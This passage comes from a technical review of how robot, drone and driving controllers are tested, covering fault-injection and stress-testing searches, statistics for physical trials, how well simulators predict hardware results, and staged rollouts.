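Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of automatically altered inputs to find ones that break it. Mohan, Yang and colleagues, in *IMUFUZZER* (2025), applied it to ArduPilot, a widely used drone controller with conventional software. They looked for attacks in which sound of a certain frequency shakes the tiny moving parts of an accelerometer or gyroscope, so that the sensor reports motion that is not happening. In the simulator, they added a wave to the true reading s(t):

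s′(t) = s(t) + A·sin(2πFt + φ),

where A is the amplitude, F the frequency and φ the phase.

The same noise can be harmless while a drone hovers and make it crash in a turn. The search therefore covers flight paths as well as noise:

1. It varies the distances between the points on the drone's route and keeps the most damaging version.
2. It varies the angles at which the drone turns, climbs and descends on that route.
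3. It tries frequencies at wide intervals, then in finer steps around the most damaging one.
4. It raises the amplitude gradually within limits measured on real sensors.

The score, called resilience, is 1 divided by the average squared control error. The error combines the gap between the drone's actual state and the controller's current target with the gap between that target and what the mission requires. Squaring gives large deviations more weight. The score falls as the drone becomes unstable, well before it crashes.

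Searching in this order takes fewer runs but can miss dangerous combinations. The program may discard a route in step 1 that would have been dangerous at a frequency it first tries in step 3.

The search found 23 distinct attacks. Six worked during any change in the drone's movement. The others needed a more specific movement, such as a turn sharper than 60 degrees or a descent steeper than 45 degrees, so a test with a single fixed route would probably have missed many of them.

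### Predicting the effect of a fault before running it

Another way to save time is to predict which faults are dangerous and simulate only those. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with DriveFI, an early tool for testing complete driving systems. Its score is

δ = d_safe − d_stop,

where d_safe is how far the vehicle can travel before it hits something and d_stop is how far it needs to stop. For a delivery robot that moves straight ahead at speed v and brakes at rate a, d_stop is v²/(2a). At 2 metres per second and a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 metres. With an obstacle 2.3 metres ahead, δ is 0.3 metres. If a fault raises the speed to 2.2 metres per second, the robot needs 2.42 metres and δ becomes −0.12.

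DriveFI selects faults in four steps:

1. It runs each driving scenario without a fault and records the variables at every moment.
2. It trains a Bayesian network, a model of which variables influence which others and how strongly, on runs with and without faults.
3. For each fault at each moment, it sets the affected variable to its faulty value. The network then predicts the vehicle's speed and direction one step later, from which the tool computes δ.
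4. It simulates only the faults that are predicted to turn a positive δ into zero or less.

Jha and colleagues considered 41 types of fault, such as full throttle or a vanished obstacle, at 2,400 moments in each of three scenarios. In less than four hours, the network selected 561 of the 295,200 candidates, and 460 of these proved hazardous in the simulator. The hazardous faults were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 moments, typically when the car first detected a pedestrian or began to brake. At most other moments, the car had time to correct itself.

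The paper claims that DriveFI is 3,690 times faster than trying every fault. That figure comes from dividing the 615 days needed to test every fault in one scenario by the four hours of prediction for all three scenarios. It also omits about 54 hours of confirming runs. Counting those hours and all three scenarios, the factor is still about 760, not including the time to produce the training runs.

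The main uncertainty is how many dangerous faults the network rejected. The network predicts only one step ahead, so it may miss faults whose effects build up slowly. Testers could estimate this number by simulating a random sample of the rejected faults.

Schmedding and colleagues use a simpler prediction for memory errors. They rank each weight by

importance = (g·w)²,

where w is the weight and g is the gradient, which measures how strongly the network's error responds to a small change in that weight. They compute the ranking from recorded driving footage and then flip bits in the highest-ranked weights. However, g describes small changes, while a flipped exponent bit can make a weight astronomically large, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

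### Looking for the likeliest failure

A search that only lowers a score may return failures that hardly ever happen. An oncoming car can always swerve into the robot's lane at the last moment, and no controller could avoid every such crash. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. A second learned agent chooses the disturbances, such as sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles, and receives these rewards:

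| When | Reward |
|---|---|
| At each step before the end | log p(xₜ given sₜ), where xₜ is the disturbance and sₜ the current state |
| At the end, after a failure | A fixed bonus |
| At the end, without a failure | −d, where d is how far the run was from failing |

Adding log probabilities has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities. If the bonus is large enough, the agent first learns to cause a failure and then looks for a more likely way to cause it. Suppose a drone crashes after either a gust that has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 or three late sensor readings that each have an independent probability of 1 in 20. The three late readings have a joint probability of 1 in 8,000, so the agent gets a higher reward for them.

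The agent doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state. It can choose the random seed at each step and return to an earlier situation by repeating the seeds that led there. Lee and colleagues used tree search, which spends more runs on the branches with high rewards so far but keeps trying others. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to simulated cars and showed that deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than tree search and found likelier failures.

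The 2018 tests examined a prototype of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, rather than a learned policy. A test counted as a failure if two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. In some of the three-aircraft failures, all three were told to climb at the same rate, which did nothing to separate them. The developers already knew about this rare problem and were working on it.

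The single most likely sequence may not belong to the most common type of failure. Suppose an arm can hit a shelf in only one way, with probability one in a million, but can drop a cup in a million ways, each with probability one in a billion. The search would return the shelf collision, even though drops are 1,000 times more common.

Lee and colleagues also adapted the method to compare two versions of a system. Two simulators receive the same seeds, and the agent gets the highest reward when only the new version fails. This would suit a retrained robot policy, whose behaviour can change in unexpected situations. From 2,700 starting situations, the search found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only the older system, TCAS, failed. These runs are not independent, because the search could keep up to ten from each starting situation. The 28 runs came from 10 situations and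 the 39 from 22.

### Results against random testing

How much a search helps depends on what random testing finds with the same resources. Only two of the four comparisons below gave both methods the same amount of time.

| Study | Guided search | Random tests | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Near-collisions from more and more of 100 starting situations as time increased | None | Same computing time |
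| Mohan and colleagues | 113 mission failures on average | 35 on average | Three runs of 24 hours each |
| Jha and colleagues | 460 hazards in 561 runs | None in 5,000 runs | Different |
| Schmedding and colleagues, LBC | Crashes in 14% of runs with the 50 top-ranked weights | Crashes in 5.9% of 1,000 runs | Compared per run, without the cost of ranking |

The aircraft result is the most convincing, because the failures were rare and random sampling found none in the same time. In the drone tests, the guided search found about three times as many failures as random search, but Mohan and colleagues counted every new combination of noise and route as a separate failure. A guided search tends to stay near a failure it has already found, so it can collect many close variants. The failures it found in the drone tests belong to 23 distinct attacks, and a fair comparison would group the random failures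 in the same way. Methods that find failures at similar rates can still differ in how many kinds they find. For example, random valid tests exposed more kinds of unsafe behaviour than EAST did at a similar violation rate.

DriveFI's comparison of Bayesian search with random testing is harder to interpret because the two probably drew from different faults. At least 460 of the search's 295,200 candidate faults are hazardous, or about 1 in 640, so 5,000 random draws from that list should have hit about eight. The random tests found none. They included 2,400 runs with bit flips in a graphics processor, and those runs used NVIDIA's driving software, while the Bayesian search tested Baidu's. The result is good evidence that most random bit flips are harmless in such a system, but weaker evidence that the search beats random selection from the same list by so much.

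Failures were not rare for LBC, which had a random crash rate of 5.9%. That is close to 6.25%, the chance that two random bits in a 32-bit weight include the top exponent bit. Perhaps most of the random crashes came from flipping that bit, whichever weight it belonged to. If so, a tester could find failures effectively by targeting that bit and ignoring the ranking. Results broken down by bit position would show whether this is true.

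Ranking helped more with the network in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. A run counted as hazardous if the car followed another too closely or left its lane by more than a set distance. Injecting faults into randomly chosen weights caused hazards in 2.6% of runs, compared with 22.7% for the 50 top-ranked weights.

### Searches on policies for robot arms

*RoboFail* (Sagar and Senanayake, 2024) used reinforcement learning to look for weaknesses in simulated arm policies for tasks such as stacking and pushing. The agent receives an image of the scene and chooses one of about 20 changes, such as a red cube or a green table. It earns 1,000 points if the arm then fails its task and loses a small amount if the arm succeeds. After training, the probability that the agent chooses a change is that change's failure score.

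Because the scores for all the changes always add up to 1, this score can't be read as the probability of failure in the changed scene, although Sagar and Senanayake state that it can. They also warn that a low score need not mean a low probability of failure. A policy that fails 90% of the time under each of 20 changes would score 0.05 for each, and so would one that fails 2% of the time under each. Even the ranking of the changes depends on the training. An agent that had fully learned its task would choose the worst change nearly every time if its training didn't also reward it for varying its choices.

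With only 20 changes, a tester may not need a search. Running each change 100 times takes 2,000 runs and estimates each failure rate with a standard error of at most five percentage points. Search becomes useful when testers combine changes, because there are 1,140 ways to choose three of 20 changes, and 142,500 if each change can have five strengths.

The clearest recent gain from search in VLAs is in finding harmful memory errors. Gao and colleagues selected three bit flips that did far more harm than hundreds of random ones. Search can also guide repairs. Guo and colleagues, for example, trained on the most damaging perturbations. Developers who do this should exclude some types of fault from training so they can test whether the repair extends to them.

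### Estimating how often failures happen

Let f(x) be the probability of conditions x in ordinary use, and let y(x) be 1 if the robot fails under those conditions and 0 if it does not. The failure rate is

p = Σ f(x)·y(x).

The direct method draws n runs from f and reports the share that fail. Its relative standard error, the typical random error as a fraction of p, is √((1 − p)/(n·p)). If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the tester wants a relative error of 10%, then

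n = (1 − p)/(0.1²·p) = 999,900,

or about a million runs.

Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing runs from another distribution, g, in which failures are more common, and then correcting for the change. Multiplying and dividing each term by g(x) leaves p the same:

p = Σ g(x)·[f(x)/g(x)]·y(x).

This is an average over runs drawn from g in which each failure counts as w(x) = f(x)/g(x) instead of 1. The estimate from n runs is therefore

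p̂ = (1/n)·Σ wᵢ·yᵢ.

Suppose an arm's camera has a serious delay in 1 of 1,000 ordinary runs. The arm fails in a tenth of the runs with the delay and never without it, so the failure probability p is 1 in 10,000. If the tester causes the delay in a tenth of all test runs, the arm fails in 1 of 100 test runs, 100 times as often as in ordinary use. Each failure has a weight of (1/1,000)/(1/10) = 1/100.

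The relative error is √((1 − q)/(n·q)), where q is the failure rate in the tests and n is the number of runs. For q = 0.01 and a relative error of 10%, n is 0.99/(0.01 · 0.01) = 9,900. About 99 of these runs would fail, and multiplying 99/9,900 by 1/100 gives the true rate of 1 in 10,000. This takes 99% fewer runs than testing at the true failure rate.

The estimate's accuracy depends on f, the assumed fraction of ordinary runs in which the delay occurs. If the delay occurs in 2 of 1,000 ordinary runs instead of 1, the true failure rate is twice the estimate, and only records from robots in use can reveal the error.

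### When the estimate comes out too low

Importance sampling works only if g gives some probability to every kind of failure that can happen under f. Suppose delays cause only 60% of the arm's failures, and wet cups that slip cause the other 40%. If every cup in the tests is dry, the estimate settles at 0.6 failures per 10,000 runs instead of 1. More runs reduce the standard error, but the estimate stays 40% too low.

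The same thing can happen when wet cups are present but too rare. Suppose failures with wet cups are 100 times less common in the tests than in use, so each one gets a weight of 100. The expected number in 9,900 runs is 0.004, so nearly every estimate leaves them out. If one occurs, it adds about 0.01 to the estimate, which is roughly 100 times the true rate. The method is correct on average over many repetitions, but a tester who runs it once will almost certainly get too low a figure.

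The tester is likely to make this mistake if they build g only from the failures the search found. Drawing a tenth of the runs from ordinary conditions limits every weight to at most 10, so a single run can no longer distort the estimate so badly. But this does little to uncover the missing failures. In 10,000 runs, only 1,000 would come from ordinary conditions, and the chance that these include a failure with a wet cup is about 4%.

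Long runs can also make the estimate less reliable. If the tester changes the probabilities at every step, the weight of a run is the product of one ratio per step. With 100 steps and ratios between 0.9 and 1.1, the weight can range from about 0.00003 to 14,000, and a few heavy runs may dominate the estimate. The tester can keep the ratio at 1 for most steps by changing the probabilities only at the few where a disturbance matters, such as when the gripper closes. Lee and colleagues note that earlier researchers had used importance sampling to find rare events faster, but without taking advantage of the order of steps in a run.

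### Failures that exist only in the simulator

The main objection to automated search is that it exploits errors in the simulator. The algorithm cannot distinguish a low score caused by a weak policy from one caused by faulty physics. Joy's simulator has unrealistic contact forces, so a search for dangerous grasps might fill its results with artefacts of the contact model. Random tests run into such artefacts too, but a search is steered towards them when they lower the score.

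In some of the failures that Lee and colleagues found, a pilot flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards an aircraft that was about to pass. Real pilots receive an earlier warning of nearby traffic, which makes such a mistake less likely. The simulator did not include the effect of that warning, so these failures were even rarer than the model implied.

Limiting the search to plausible disturbances, as adaptive stress testing does through its reward, helps filter out failures that depend on absurd behaviour by other vehicles, provided the probabilities are realistic. Failures caused by faulty simulated physics can still appear, because even an ordinary grasp can trigger a wrong contact force.

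Limits measured on hardware also have gaps. Mohan and colleagues measured how far sound at 5.3 kilohertz, the resonant frequency of the MPU-6050 accelerometer, could shift the sensor's readings, and kept the simulated noise within that range. However, the five attacks found for this sensor use frequencies between 11.2 and 40 kilohertz, and the measurement does not show that sound at those frequencies would shift the readings as far.

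The stronger reply is to repeat the failure on a physical robot. Mohan and colleagues aimed an ultrasonic speaker at the gyroscope of a real drone and played the same noise during three flights. The drone had only minor instability when it hovered and when it flew in a straight line, but it crashed on a route with more varied movements. These results support their central claim that the effect of an attack depends on what the drone is doing.

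Replaying a simulated failure on the robot can expose a false alarm, but it cannot reveal failures that the simulator cannot produce. Physical trials are needed to measure how accurately simulators predict physical behaviour in general. To estimate what share of simulated failures are real, testers should replay a random sample rather than the most dramatic ones. If 12 of 20 recur on the robot, the estimated share is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36 to 81%. A failure that depends on exact timing may be real even if it does not recur at the first attempt, so each failure needs several attempts.

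## Physical trials and how well simulation predicts them

After each physical trial, a person has to reset the scene by hand, for example by putting a cup back, while a simulator resets it instantly. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) gives this manual work as a reason physical evaluation is slow and hard to scale. Conditions also change during a day of testing as the light shifts, the gripper's pads wear down, and the cup ends up in a slightly different place after each reset. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) notes that trials from the same starting position can end differently, partly because policies react to small changes in lighting or placement.

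Injecting faults makes physical trials more dangerous. A tester can't use a real hand to find out whether an arm hits a person when its camera lags, and jamming a joint may ruin the arm. Testers can avoid some of these hazards by using props, but a rubber hand doesn't pull away as a person's hand might.

### What robot developers report

*A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020) surveyed 82 robotics developers. Of these, 85% had used simulation for testing, and 60% of that group had also used it in automated tests. The developers described ten broad kinds of difficulty with simulators. The survey reached them through online robotics communities, and simulator users may have been more willing to answer, so the 85% could be too high for the whole field.

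In *Robotics Software Engineering* (2020), developers of service robots stressed the importance of physical testing, despite its expense, because simulations are inaccurate. Testing was among their most common ways of assuring quality, yet they named robustness and validation as their top challenges.

There is little newer evidence from companies. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), eight participants tried new simulation tools at ANYbotics, which makes legged inspection robots. Six found tests easier to define than before. Three said automatic test generation made them significantly more efficient, while four found it about as fast as their existing methods but valued the automation. The researchers had adapted the tools to the team's requests during a pilot phase, so the good ratings may not carry over to other companies.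 *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviews 247 papers on robot testing and still describes failures as hard to anticipate, because robots work in such varied surroundings.

### What trials without a failure prove

Suppose a robot fails each trial independently with probability p. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

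(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Trials, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Twenty successes in a row do not rule out a failure rate of one in eight. If the robot fails once in the 20 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to 21.6%. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 trials would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 1,000 hours at two minutes per trial.

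The bound also applies only to the conditions that the trials sample. Twenty trials with one cup, in one place and under one lamp, give little information about other cups. If the tester changes the policy after the tenth trial, the first ten do not count towards the bound for the new version.

### How many trials a comparison needs

Comparing two policies is also expensive. Let their true success rates be p₁ and p₂, with average p̄. A two-sided test at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, needs this many trials per policy:

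n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. For rates of 80% and 90%, the square brackets contain 0.990 + 0.421 = 1.411. Dividing its square, 1.99, by 0.1² gives about 199 trials per policy, or 398 in total.

Badithela and colleagues report that most research studies run only 20 to 40 trials. With 40 per policy, the test would detect the difference between 80% and 90% success only about a quarter of the time. Larger effects take far fewer trials to detect. If a fault cuts success from 90% to 60%, 32 trials with the fault and 32 without it are enough. Physical tests of serious faults can therefore be practical even when detecting small differences between healthy policies would take too many trials.

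### Blind and sequential comparison

More trials do not correct for conditions that favour one policy. An evaluator who hopes the new policy wins may place the cup in a slightly easier position for it, or count a doubtful grasp as a success. If one policy runs in the morning and the other in the afternoon, a change in daylight could also decide the result.

A team at the Toyota Research Institute set out to prevent this in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The study compares policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one, in 1,800 physical trials. Each comparison went as follows:

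1. The evaluator arranged the objects to match a picture of the intended scene, overlaid on the live camera image.
2. The software ran one of the policies without revealing which one.
3. The evaluator answered yes-or-no questions about the run, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple.
4. The evaluator restored the scene, and the next policy ran from the same starting conditions.
5. After every policy had run once, in random order, the evaluator set up a new scene.

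Each policy had 50 runs per task and condition. The team aimed for tasks with success rates around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to observe. Even at that rate, a single comparison with 50 runs per policy has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the gap is at least about 28 percentage points. The policies trained on many tasks and then given extra training on the tested task did significantly better on two of three familiar physical tasks. The lack of a significant difference on the third is weak evidence that the policies are equally good.

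To check the scoring, the team also had other staff review about 27% of nearly 2,700 physical runs, and they disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.31% of cases. That rate of disagreement hardly matters when comparing a policy that succeeds in 40% of runs with one that succeeds in 70%, but it would matter a great deal to a tester trying to show that a robot fails in fewer than 1% of runs.

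Testers want to stop once the result looks clear, but with an ordinary 5% test, each extra look at the data adds another chance of a false alarm. Five evenly spaced looks raise the overall chance to about 14%. A sequential test allows for repeated looks. In one simple version, which works like a bet, the tester starts with a score of 1 and ignores pairs of runs in which both policies succeed or both fail. For each remaining pair, the tester multiplies the score by 1.5 if the new policy succeeded and by 0.5 if it failed.

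If the policies are equally good, these two outcomes are equally likely and the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1. The chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks it. Eight wins without a loss raise the score to 1.5⁸, or about 25.6. The Toyota team used a different sequential test, designed for small samples, which also keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5%. To compare several policies on one task, they used a stricter threshold for each pair.

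Blind trials cannot correct mistakes made before the trials. After the evaluation, the team found an error in how it had scaled the training data, which may have weakened the policies that received no extra training on the task. The team also tested only one trained copy of each policy, and a copy retrained on the same data might perform differently.

### Three measures of agreement

Researchers usually check a simulator by running several policies both in simulation and on hardware. The Pearson correlation r measures how closely the two sets of average scores follow a straight line, and it equals 1 when they fall exactly on a rising line. Spearman's correlation does the same for the policies' ranks. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious the ranking mistakes are. For each policy, it takes the largest gap in real scores between that policy and any other that the simulator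 wrongly ranks above or below it. The MMRV is the average of these gaps, and a value of 0 means the simulator's ranking is right.

None of these measures shows whether the success rates themselves are right. Suppose three policies succeed in 80, 60 and 40% of physical runs, and in 50, 30 and 10% of simulated ones. Then r is 1 and MMRV is 0, but every simulated rate is 30 points too low. A developer could rely on this simulator to choose the best policy, but that policy's failure rate would be 50% in simulation and 20% in physical runs.

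A high r from a few policies is also weak evidence. With four policies, r has to reach about 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

### From SIMPLER to scanned rooms

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced SIMPLER, which simulates two common robot set-ups. They replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the joints' stiffness and damping until the simulated arm followed the real arm's path. They placed a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects and matched the colours of the objects and the arm to the real ones.

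In about 1,500 evaluation episodes, the simulated results followed the physical ones closely. For six policies on one robot, r averaged 0.924 and MMRV 0.056 over three kinds of task. The success rates matched less well. In a test with three policies that opened and closed drawers, the average gap was 13.6 percentage points with all the visual adjustments and 27.2 without any. One policy, Octo-Base, never succeeded with the original simulated arm colours but reached 29.3% with one adjusted version. Li and colleagues say they aim to compare policies, not to reproduce exact behaviour.

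SIMPLER agreed much less well with hardware when another team tested it on newer policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators using five VLAs, 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 physical ones. The average r was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM. The policies, tasks and scene changes all differed from those in the original study, so SIMPLER's fall from 0.924 has no single clear cause. The fall still shows that a simulator's agreement with hardware in one study may not carry over to other policies.

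The physical ranking in that comparison is uncertain too. For each type of change, each policy had five physical runs on each of nine tasks, or 45 runs in total. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about seven points, so two policies a few points apart could easily swap ranks if the runs were repeated.

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds the simulated scene from a scan of the real one. A user films the room for a few minutes, and software turns the film into thousands of small coloured discs that together look like the room from any angle. The software also extracts solid surfaces for the physics engine. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total. The paper tested four VLAs in six scenes, with 20 physical and 50 simulated runs per policy and scene. The correlation (r) between simulated and physical results averaged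 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81.

These results depended on training each policy for 1,000 extra steps before the simulated tests, on data that included about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies reliably. Extra training in the simulator also raised the average r with REALM, from 0.79 to 0.88. However, the policy tested in simulation then has different weights from the original. This may be harmless for comparing designs, but it is a problem for finding a rare failure or a sensitive memory bit in one particular set of weights.

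Jain and colleagues also tested whether LIBERO scores predict physical performance. Nearly all their policies scored between 90 and 95% on this benchmark after training for it, but their performance on hardware ranged from poor to good. Much of the evidence on disturbed commands, bit flips and locked joints in VLAs comes from LIBERO. Scores under faults vary more than clean scores and may be more informative, but this comparison did not include them.

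### Learned video simulators

A learned video simulator, often called a world model, is a neural network that takes camera images and a robot's planned movements and generates the images that should follow. It has no explicit physics. The policy receives the generated images and chooses its next movements, and the cycle repeats. Testers can create new scenes easily because they don't need three-dimensional models of the objects.

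*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind, 2025) compared predictions from the video model Veo with physical results for eight versions of a policy on five tasks. The whole study included more than 1,600 physical trials. The simulator ranked the versions well but predicted lower success rates than the physical trials showed. People judged each generated run, which lasted only eight seconds. Contact with small objects was a weak point, and in one run an object appeared from nowhere beside the gripper.

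More recent work often reports a higher correlation. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares predicted and physical results for six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions (540 runs in total), and finds an r of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002. With only six policies, the true correlation could be as low as about 0.85. The simulator received the first image and the full sequence of the policy's actions, and GPT-5 judged the resulting video. If those actions came from the physical session, the test was easier than a closed-loop test, because the policy never had to respond to a generated image. In that case, the robot would also have to carry out each run before the simulator could predict it.

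*ProWorld* (2026) closes the loop with a network that generates both the camera views and the robot's readings of its own position, and gives both to the policy after each action. With three policies on four tasks, r was 0.95. *Physical Canvas* (2026) also tests three policies on four tasks, using three batches of 20 scenes for each pairing of policy and task. Training the simulator with extra information about the scene's state raised the average r within a task from 0.602 to 0.885.

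A simulator that predicts real results well in one laboratory may not do so in another. When Jain and colleagues tested Ctrl-World, an openly available video simulator, in their varied scenes, it often generated false images during contact with objects and clearly misranked the policies, with a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.22.

| Simulator | Policies | Physical runs | Agreement with hardware |
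|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER (Li and colleagues) | 6 | Part of about 1,500 episodes | r = 0.924 |
| REALM (*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*) | 5 | 1,115 | r = 0.79, or 0.88 after extra training |
| Scanned scenes (Jain and colleagues) | 4 | 480 | r = 0.9 |
| Video, given the actions (*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*) | 6 | 540 | r = 0.983 |
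| Video, closed loop (*Physical Canvas*) | 3 | 720 | r = 0.885 |

### Predicting a failure rate

Predicted success rates can be too low or too high, so a tester cannot treat simulated results as cautious estimates. Veo's predictions were too low. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compares three policies on three tasks and reports that two video simulators predicted success rates that were too high. That study had only five physical runs per policy and task, so it can show the direction of the error better than its size.

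*DreamTrue* (2026) gives a plausible reason for such optimism. When the gripper missed an object, an existing video simulator sometimes showed the task succeeding anyway. Its predictions for four VLAs roughly followed

predicted success = 0.919 × actual success + 0.087.

A policy that never succeeds would score about 9%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would score about 91%, so the error is largest for the worst policies. A new training method reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Both averages were measured against results from a physics simulator, so the errors on hardware could be larger.

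A good correlation can also hide differences in accuracy. *Beckmann World Models* (2026) compares two video simulators on seven policies, with 300 paired trials each. Their correlations were similar, but one had an average error of 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the other 0.020. These tests also used a physics simulator as the standard.

Even ordinary physics simulators can underestimate how well a robot will perform. In the Toyota study, two tasks went better on hardware than in simulation. For one of them, turning a mug the right way up, the gap came mostly from the stopping rule. The simulator stopped each run after a fixed time, while the human evaluator let the robot finish. When the team applied the same time limit to the physical runs, success fell to a similarly low level. Testers should therefore check stopping rules before blaming the physics.

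*GigaWorld-1* (2026) proposes that a simulator should preserve policies' ranking, success rates and risks, but its central measure, a correlation between success rates, does not measure risk. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, finds the models' predictions useful for ranking policies, although predicted and real success rates do not always match.

### Agreement under faults

Most of the evidence on how well simulation agrees with physical trials comes from robots without faults, though several studies change the scene. Li and colleagues varied the lighting, background, table surface, camera position and surrounding objects. New patterned table surfaces lowered success by an average of 25% on hardware and 24% in simulation. In simulation, Octo-Base was also more sensitive than another policy to the arm's appearance, and the same was true when they wrapped the real arm in gift paper.

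The Veo simulator predicted which changes would harm one policy most, with a correlation of r = 0.86 across four kinds of change. Unfamiliar target objects did the most harm and extra objects on the table did the least. In the comparison of three simulators, unfamiliar objects did the most harm on hardware, followed by a changed layout. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena the changed layout did the most harm.

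None of these three studies included trials with a locked joint, a delayed command or corrupted policy memory. Agreement between simulation and physical trials under new lighting is poor evidence that they would agree under such faults, because lighting mainly tests whether the simulated images look right, while a locked joint also tests the simulated mechanics. Jain and colleagues used default contact settings and let users estimate the objects' masses. This was accurate enough to rank policies on healthy arms, but may not be when a faulty arm drags a cup along the table.

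A video simulator could also make a policy seem more tolerant of faults than it is, for two reasons. A network that learned from recordings of working arms may generate the movement that a healthy arm would have made. Faults also make policies fail more often, and *DreamTrue* found the largest errors where success was lowest.

Testers could measure how well simulation predicts a fault's effect by running the same policy with and without the fault, both in simulation and on hardware, and comparing how much the success rate drops in each. Flight tests with a frozen tail surface came close to this design, and simulation predicted the aircraft's response better than it predicted the pilots' ratings.

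Video simulators may still be useful for finding hazards that nobody wants to stage. The Google DeepMind team edited dangerous objects into pictures of a table and ran a policy in the generated scenes. In one scene, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly. In another, it followed an instruction to close a laptop even though scissors were lying on the keyboard. Both failures recurred in physical tests with props. These are selected examples, so they do not show what share of the generated failures would occur on hardware.

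### Correcting simulated runs with physical ones

If a simulator's average is wrong by a steady amount, a few physical trials can measure the error and correct it. Badithela and colleagues do this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. Let Yᵢ be the physical score in scene i and fᵢ the simulated score in a copy of that scene. With n paired scenes and N further simulated ones, the estimate is

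μ̂ = (average of f over the N further scenes) + (average of Yᵢ − fᵢ over the n pairs).

Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 further simulated scenes. In 60 paired scenes, it succeeds 51 times on the robot (85%) and 45 times in simulation (75%). Adding the 10-point correction to 70% gives an estimate of 80%. This is lower than the 85% from the physical trials alone because the policy's higher simulated success rate in the 60 scenes suggests that they were easier than average.

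The method reduces uncertainty only if simulated and physical results tend to agree scene by scene. If both scores have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of Yᵢ − fᵢ is 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than σ² only when ρ is above 0.5. Here ρ is the correlation across individual runs of one policy, not across the averages of several policies. A simulator can rank policies almost perfectly and still be useless for reducing uncertainty if it cannot predict which scenes a given policy will fail in. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that changing the policy requires new validation, even if the simulator stays the same.

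Badithela and colleagues first tested a policy that had learned to put a toy tomato on a plate and now had to pick up other objects. They ran physical trials with 60 objects, each in five starting positions, and simulated up to 700 more objects. The correlation between simulated and physical results across scenes was 0.72. Adding the simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. By the team's measure, achieving this with physical trials alone would have taken over 25% more of them. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. When they left out that policy's hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulation gave no benefit.

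Adding simulated runs reduces uncertainty only to a limit, because uncertainty about the correction depends on the number of physical trials. For the second policy, the interval had nearly stopped shrinking after 500 additional simulated runs. The method also assumes that the paired scenes and the additional simulated scenes come from the same population. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects and took most of the simulated ones from an existing collection. If the objects in that collection were easier to grasp, the estimate would be too high, and the paired trials would not reveal the error.

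A correction measured on a healthy robot also does not apply to one with a locked joint, so each important fault needs its own paired trials. Rare failures are even harder to correct for. If 60 paired runs contain no failures in simulation or on the physical robot, the measured correction is zero. The simulator could still miss a kind of failure that occurs in up to 4.9% of physical runs, and adding more simulated runs would not lower that figure.

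## How staged rollouts are designed and what each stage can prove

Simulation and physical trials do not find every fault before a developer releases a robot. A rollout usually moves through replay of recorded data, shadow mode, operation with a safety operator, operation without one in a small domain, and expansion.

### Replay and shadow mode

In replay, the developer feeds recorded sensor data to a new policy and compares its commands with what an earlier controller or a person did. The developer can test every new version on the same recorded near-collision, and can use a wrapper to delay or cover the images and see how the commands change. However, the recordings contain only situations that some robot has already met. If the policy also trained on them, its results will look too good.

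Shadow mode tests a controller on live data. Axios' *How to train a self-driving car* (2019) describes how Tesla computed what a car would have done with Autopilot on and compared this with what the driver did. Running shadow mode on a robot's own computer can reveal late outputs, missing sensor messages and conditions that the training data lacked.

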